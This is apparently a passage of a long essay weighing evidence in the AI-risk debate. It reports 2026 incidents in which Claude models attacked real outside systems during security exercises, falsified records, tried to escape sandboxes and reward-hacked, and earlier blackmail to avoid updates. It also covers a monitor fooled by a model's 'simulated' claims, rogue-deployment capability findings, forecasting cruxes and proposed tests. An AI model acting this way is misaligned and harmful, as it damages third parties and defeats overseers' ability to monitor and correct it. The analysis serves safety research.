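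Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, a model taking part in a security exercise was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

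- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. It assumed that this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model tried to break into several outside systems and got into one. It stopped when it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model usually carried on.
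- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after its intended target had become unavailable. It tried eight times to abandon the task.

A fifth case shows that the configuration error wasn't the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model took unauthorized actions then too, as Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

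In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September it had revised this view. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The researchers also reran the episode from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The model said the target might be real in about 11% of reruns without evidence that it was real and 88% with such evidence, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases.

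Anthropic concluded that its models reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued a task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything.

Some experiments also connect these attacks to reward hacking, a common flaw in training where a model gets a high score by exploiting a mistake in a task instead of doing what the developers wanted. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested never did. Learning to cheat on tasks had apparently made the model more willing to carry out an attack, which is much worse than cheating.

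Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason some of its models try to escape restricted computing environments more often than others. It hasn't confirmed this, but it believes its newer models have benefited from its efforts to remove training tasks that a model could exploit.

Suppose the reader at 20% thinks that a year with failures this serious was 90% likely if the ruin argument's conclusion is true and 60% likely if it is false:

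1/4 × 0.90/0.60 = 0.375

The reader's estimate rises to about 27%. By the same figures, a year without such failures would have lowered it to about 6%. The numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who became more worried in the summer of 2026 should be able to say how much less worried they would have become without such failures.

### Alien, human-like or reckless

Yudkowsky and Soares had already listed six cases of AI misbehaviour in their book's online supplement, on the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* The first is the blackmail and scheming of Claude Opus 4. In another Anthropic test, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill someone to avoid an update. The other four are a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a version of ChatGPT that flattered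 its users, and chatbots that encouraged people's delusions.

They think these cases look "just like" what one would expect if AI models had alien drives that only happen to coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. The delusions are their best example. The same models will readily say that encouraging a psychotic person's beliefs is harmful, so ignorance can't explain why the models do it.

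Barnett and colleagues reply that every case on the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They point out that Hitler was a real person. They also say such behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic.

They are right that blackmail, flattery and cheating aren't alien. But people have done nearly every bad thing a chatbot can do, so this reply would work against almost any list of failures. The alien theory has a similar problem, because Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI's drives are probably too peculiar for anyone to guess, which makes it hard to name a failure that wouldn't fit the theory.

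Some of their other examples are harder to describe as human behaviour. GPT-5 can write tortured prose that other language models rate as delightful, and an earlier Claude model repeatedly walled players of the video game *Minecraft* into a small box to protect them.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. This rarity supports Barnett and colleagues, although most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. The rates were far higher in situations that did.

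The origin of the blackmail complicates both readings. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks Claude learned it mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If so, Claude was behaving like an AI villain that people had invented, which isn't quite an alien drive or a human one. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith suggests that learning from so much human writing may give models fairly human-like concepts of things such as honesty. But a model can have the concept of honesty without caring about being honest.

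To tell the explanations apart, we need situations in which they predict different behaviour.

| Situation | Recklessness | Human-like drives | Alien drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task has an easy, honest solution | The agent uses it | The agent uses it unless it has a familiar motive not to, such as self-preservation | The agent may still do something else that nobody asked for |
| Someone clearly forbids the action | It stops | It may stop, or it may make excuses | It stops only while it expects to get caught |
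| The task is over | It does nothing more | It may act on a grudge or a loyalty | It keeps pursuing the same odd aim, even in unrelated settings |

Recklessness best explains Anthropic's incidents. When the researchers added a line saying that Mythos 5 was on the public internet, it never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder to stick to the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when given just beforehand, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. An agent with a secret aim would have had little reason to stop so readily.

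But Mythos 5 also gave excuses, as people do. It was about twice as likely to write that it might be doing real harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to explain this way. They knew they were outside their task, and some falsified their records, so they weren't just careless. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have risked failing for the sake of the group. People do make such sacrifices, so the agents may have learned teamwork from human writing. But few people would help attack a company to find out how someone was marking their test. Researchers could give similar agents the passing score without making them earn it, and see whether they still attacked anyone. If they didn't, the score was probably all they had wanted.

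The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones. METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that training gives AI the wrong goals, not that its drives are alien. The attack on Hugging Face supports that premise even if the agents' motive would be familiar to any student. A superintelligence that cared only about its score could still be deadly if people got in its way. Barnett and colleagues can reply that in 2025 they named reward hacking as a plausible future risk and denied only that such faults would lead to extinction. If the cause is a recognizable fault such as recklessness, developers also have a better chance of training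 it away.

### Failures that developers corrected

They have already done this with the blackmail. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its tests for such behaviour, whereas Opus 4 had blackmailed people up to 96% of the time. Its researchers found that their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, even though models were by then also working as agents.

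Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include the model's ethical reasoning lowered the rate to 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which Claude advised people who faced ethical dilemmas. Those examples looked nothing like the test, which is a reason to think the model had learned something general and not just how to pass it.

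This strongly supports Barnett and colleagues. Anthropic found the fault in a test, worked out the probable cause and corrected it before it led to a disaster. But Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the test, and found that the model almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The 2026 incidents then happened in a situation Anthropic had never tested, a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real.

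Anthropic has made some progress on these newer faults. It built a simulation of the exercise and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. It also measured how often each model tried to escape its restricted computing environment during ordinary programming work.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to get out during programming work |
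| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column is what we would hope to see if developers were learning from their mistakes. The first column is less encouraging because the newest models are far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Whenever the newest models did harm, though, their output expressed the correct belief that the situation was fake.

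Anthropic didn't find a definite cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a mistake of its own. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them in settings that taught it to give up when it couldn't finish a task legitimately. The two versions scored about equally well on alignment, but employees found the one without this training much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the training probably made the model worse. So the company had a partial remedy and didn't use it, which is closer to Christiano's worry about commercial incentives than to Yudkowsky's claim that the problem is too hard.

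People can correct only the failures they notice. Anthropic's first search missed the January 2026 incident with Opus 4.6, and the company didn't find it until August. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. Without those claims, it flagged about half. If a more capable model could mislead its monitors on purpose, we could learn little about undiscovered failures from a list of corrected ones.

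A failure and its correction are separate pieces of evidence and can point in opposite directions. Take the reader who rose from 20% to 27% because of the year's failures. Suppose this reader thinks that a lasting correction is 80% likely if the ruin argument's conclusion is false and 56% likely if it is true, because even a doomed developer could fix many faults in weaker systems. If the correction lasts, the odds become:

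0.375 × 0.56/0.80 ≈ 0.26

That is a probability of about 21%, almost back to the reader's starting estimate. If the correction fails, the likelihoods are 44% and 20%, and the estimate rises to about 45%. On these numbers, the reader learns more from whether the correction lasts than from the original failure. The blackmail hasn't returned in Anthropic's tests, but the company needs to see whether its remedies for recklessness still work on more capable models, in situations it didn't anticipate in training.

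## Which future observations would change minds on each side?

People who disagree about AI risk can say in advance what evidence should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 22 people to do this over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in a 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a 2025 *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

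Eleven of the participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well and were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than most people in the debate do, as either extinction or a collapse that would leave humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably but AI made all the important decisions wouldn't count.

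| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
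| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable this century, and nearly agreed about the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI would take over from humans and whether it could kill everyone. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

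### How little anyone moved

Researchers call this kind of project an adversarial collaboration. The participants debated on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

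Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, mostly by tiny amounts.

Scholars in other fields have also found it hard to change each other's minds this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of those surveyed said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had often run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants mostly exchanged existing arguments, and the evidence they were waiting for didn't exist yet.

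A single observation is also unlikely to close so wide a gap. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the odds rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 208:

(0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.0012/0.9988) ≈ 208

It would take equally strong evidence in the other direction to move a worried person down to 0.12%.

### The best crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of the main dispute. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions, one of which had a deadline after 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how likely a catastrophe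 must be if the event didn't happen.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. This question was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. No other question came first for more than seven pairs.

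Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the three abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so the gap would widen from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3. If METR didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives the finding a probability of about 22%, so the gap they should expect is:

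0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is only about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the reduction is 5.35% of the gap, or 1.2 points. By either measure, learning the answer to the best question that 22 well-informed people found in two months would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

Most of the expected agreement would come from the worried group relaxing if nothing alarming happened by 2030. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding. The worried group was less sure what the finding would mean, because it would suggest both that danger was close and that people were testing AI well enough to notice.

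Other questions mattered to only one group. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment came to agree on a theoretical solution, the median worried participant would lower their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics cared more about visible harm, but if AI caused two disasters within three years, and the second killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage, the median sceptic would still put the chance at only 1.3%.

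Both groups also said they would be strongly influenced by people like themselves. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. Most sceptics said this would not change their own estimates. It is reasonable to be influenced by people you trust if you expect them to change their minds only for good reasons. But questions like these don't identify those reasons, so they are poor tests of the argument itself.

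### What has happened since

At least one of the questions now has an answer. It was whether, by 2030, AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or any of the problems still open on David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof in November 2026 meets the condition. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%, so the sceptics were somewhat closer. But they don't have a better record on mathematics overall. In an earlier FRI tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025.

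The proof should not change either group's mind much about catastrophe, judging by their own forecasts. The worried group's median forecast was a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't.

The best crux is still open, but METR has published evidence that bears on it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another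 assessment for late 2026.

Whether that is close to a "yes" depends on what counts as avoiding being switched off. An AI system might rent computers from several cloud companies, so that other copies would keep running if someone shut one down. Breaking into well-guarded data centres and hiding there would be much harder. FRI's question could mean either, and METR's distinction between small and highly robust deployments shows how much the choice matters. If the two sides don't agree on a meaning before the next assessment, both could claim to be right based on the same finding.

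Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power in one of several ways, including hacking. The 2026 break-ins seem to meet the hacking condition. But ending a test or retraining a model isn't the same as trying to destroy it, so the break-ins don't clearly settle the question.

A third question was whether an AI system would, without being asked, write better software for creating AI and deploy it without permission. AI has become much better at the research this would require. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Also, AI that does research for its developers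 isn't acting without permission.

### The value of a question

FRI compares questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Call the catastrophe *U* and the possible crux *C*. The formula is:

VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*))

*D* measures the distance between a new estimate *p* and an old one *q*:

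*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If *p* is right, replacing *q* with *p* should improve a forecaster's accuracy score by *D*. A logarithmic score gives more weight to a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% than to one from 15% to 15.1%, which makes sense because the first doubles the risk.

Take a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 10% chance of an event that would raise this to 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to:

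(0.20 − 0.10 × 0.40) / 0.90 ≈ 0.178

That is a drop from 20% to 17.8%. Using logarithms to base 10, as FRI does, the value of information is:

0.10 × *D*(0.40, 0.20) + 0.90 × *D*(0.178, 0.20) ≈ 0.0052

The most informative question possible would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, and would be worth about 0.217. The event is therefore worth about 2.4% of that. A more dramatic event that would raise the estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, is worth about 0.8%. Shocking scenarios are often poor cruxes because people who think them very unlikely learn little when they don't happen.

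McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to see whether interviews could produce better questions than the ones people already forecast online. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and then which further events would change it again. The answers form a tree in which each branch has its own probability. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose answers led to one of the best questions.

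The interviews led to 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, using ratings from eight superforecasters. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

| Question | Share of a perfect answer's value |
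| --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI takes important rights or freedoms from many people in a country, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best popular question: an effort to align superintelligence succeeds | 0.28% |
| Another popular question: AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |

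One possible answer to the second question is that AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The ninefold gain in informativeness is modest because the popular questions were nearly useless. The popular questions were also at a disadvantage, since people usually choose them out of interest in the answers rather than to predict extinction. Most of the experts interviewed were worried about AI, while the superforecasters who rated the questions were sceptical, and there were only eight raters. Still, the results suggest that people spend too much time arguing about when AI will match human intelligence, since the answer would hardly change their view of the risk.

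The most informative question on the list is about AI killing large numbers of people. It would be much better to find evidence that is nearly as convincing before such deaths occur.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

All of these calculations use people's own probabilities. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to work out the risk of an asteroid impact. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no well-tested theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A good record of forecasting elections is a reason to trust someone's judgement about elections, but it doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk of something unprecedented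 from a 0.01% risk.

Forecasters are calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This is very hard to check for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens:

0.999¹⁰⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

A hundred correct predictions that nothing would happen favour the second forecaster by only 2.5 to 1. Human extinction can't happen 100 times, so nobody will ever have such a record for it.

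Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and most research on forecasting skill covers two years or less. They also don't know whether people can accurately predict how an event would change their own views. The answers could change a lot with more thought. After ten minutes, the worried group's median forecast was that two escalating AI disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast if the disasters didn't happen.

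Their defence is that people disagree about AI policy with or without numbers, and numbers make it easier to see where they disagree. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, says the experts and the forecasters may both be wrong, but other people can at least compare their own views with a stated starting point. Most of the questions will also have answers by 2030, so we will see which group was more accurate about the next few years, though that won't show who is right about 2100.

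Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right about the headline figures. A government shouldn't treat 0.12% or 20% as it would treat an insurer's estimate. But the objection applies less to the search for cruxes. If someone says they would be much less worried once researchers had a convincing theory of alignment, we learn what they consider important even if their numbers are badly calibrated.

Probabilities also don't distinguish chance from ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star, and three other sides might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility, because uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance. On this approach,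 a good test narrows the gap between the two numbers, like looking at one of the three uncertain sides. Finding a blank lowers the upper number to 3/6, and finding a star raises the lower number to 2/6.

### Three ways alignment could turn out

*Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In easy scenarios, present methods or modest improvements on them are enough to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but people can avoid it with a lot of scientific and engineering work. In hard scenarios, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than humans or give it the right values, so people shouldn't build one. MIRI's view of present methods is closest to the hard scenarios, though MIRI hopes researchers will eventually solve the problem.

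Anthropic warns that a hard scenario may look like an easy one until AI is very powerful, so good safety results can make both scenarios more likely. Suppose a reader gives the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The next generation of models then passes all its safety tests. The reader thought this was 90% likely in the easy scenario, 50% in the intermediate one and 80% in the hard one, where problems stay hidden. The new probabilities are about 40%, 37% and 24%. The results count mainly against the intermediate scenario, in which researchers would keep finding problems and fixing them. These numbers are invented, and a reader who expects visible problems in the hard scenario would get a different answer. To tell the easy and hard scenarios apart, we need results that we would expect in only one of them.

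Two senior researchers at Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that today's models are mostly well aligned but that the hardest problems haven't arrived yet. People can still check most of what current models do, but they will eventually have to oversee systems more intelligent than they are and make sure those systems behave well in situations nobody can check. He was particularly worried that training AI on long tasks in the real world would reward it for seeking power.

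Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026). He pointed out that newer models were doing better on alignment tests. He also argued that people can build an AI system that they trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and it can then help align the next one, so they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves.

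Hubinger and Leike could each cite events from 2026 in support of their views. The break-ins involved agents working on long tasks, and some of the evidence linked such behaviour to training that rewarded cheating, which is close to what Hubinger feared. Anthropic then reduced some of these faults in newer models, as Leike would expect. Neither man would have been very surprised by either development, so these events don't help much in deciding between their views.

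Testing Leike's plan directly would be more useful. Researchers could give an AI system alignment problems that they have already solved, keep the solutions secret, and add some tempting wrong answers. They could see whether reviewers who don't know the solutions can tell good research from research that only looks good. If the reviewers often approved bad work, Leike's plan would look much less safe. If they rarely did, even when the AI was better at research than they were, Hubinger's worry about oversight would look less serious. Researchers could repeat the test with each new model.

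### Looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. If researchers could read a model's goals directly, they might be able to test MIRI's claim that training produces the wrong goals, even if the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team would now focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it hard to explain completely how a model works. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

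This is mixed evidence. Someone who expected researchers to understand neural networks fully before AI became dangerous should now be less confident. One FRI question was whether, by 2030, researchers would build a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and have a theoretical explanation of why it never would. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance. If it happened, they would have lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 8%, mostly because of what it would show about our understanding of these models. Anthropic's change of priorities makes that kind of understanding by 2030 look less likely. But people may be able to detect dangers in a model without a complete explanation of how it works.

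How much a monitor can tell us depends on how often it would notice a hidden goal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model secretly plans to escape. A monitor would raise the alarm in 80% of such cases, and also in 5% of cases where there is no plan. If it stays silent, the odds become:

1/4 × 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.053

The reader's estimate falls to 5%. If the monitor would notice only 30% of such plans, it falls only to about 16%.

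Researchers can estimate how often a monitor works by training some models to have a secret goal and checking whether people who don't know the goal can use the monitor to find it. But a deliberately trained goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident. A good test would use a monitor that developers had never used in training, so the models couldn't have learned to hide their thoughts from it. The evidence would be most convincing if the monitor kept finding secret goals in more capable models and then found none in models that people planned to use.

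### Tests for each premise

FRI's participants proposed several of the tests below, and the others come from people on either side of the dispute. Evidence against a premise is often something that fails to happen by a certain date, so it can build up safely over several years, while evidence in favour may arrive suddenly and leave little time to act. A test will give people enough time to act only if they have agreed beforehand what the result would mean and what they would do about it.

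| Premise | Observation against it | Observation for it | Who proposed the test | Could it arrive before the danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will quickly go far beyond human level | By 2030, no sudden leap in efficiency | The computing power needed for a record score in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | Participants in the project by Rosenberg and colleagues | Yes, but a leap might leave very little time |
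| A very capable AI will pursue goals and resist being switched off | Capable agents accept shutdown when they could prevent it and don't suspect a test | Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power on its own | The observation for it comes from participants in the same project; the one against it follows from MIRI's argument | Yes, in systems too weak to win |
| Training will give AI the wrong goals | Models resist every attempt to get around their training, without separate filters | Reliable monitors find harmful goals that tests of behaviour missed | Kovarik proposed the first; the second follows from Anthropic's work on monitors | Probably, if the tools improve fast enough |
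| AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity | METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that AI still can't copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | It finds that AI can do all three | Participants in the project by Rosenberg and colleagues | Yes, though AI that can do all three may still be far from able to kill everyone |
| People won't solve alignment in time | AI speeds up alignment research greatly while it is still too weak to take over | AI doubles the pace of AI research but does little for alignment | Christiano and Leike both expect the first | Yes, and perhaps soon |
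| Lessons from weaker AI won't carry over | Safety methods keep working as well as predicted when models gain new ways to cause harm | Methods that worked on one generation repeatedly fail on the next | It follows from the dispute between Collier and Harms | Only in part, because nobody can safely test the last step |
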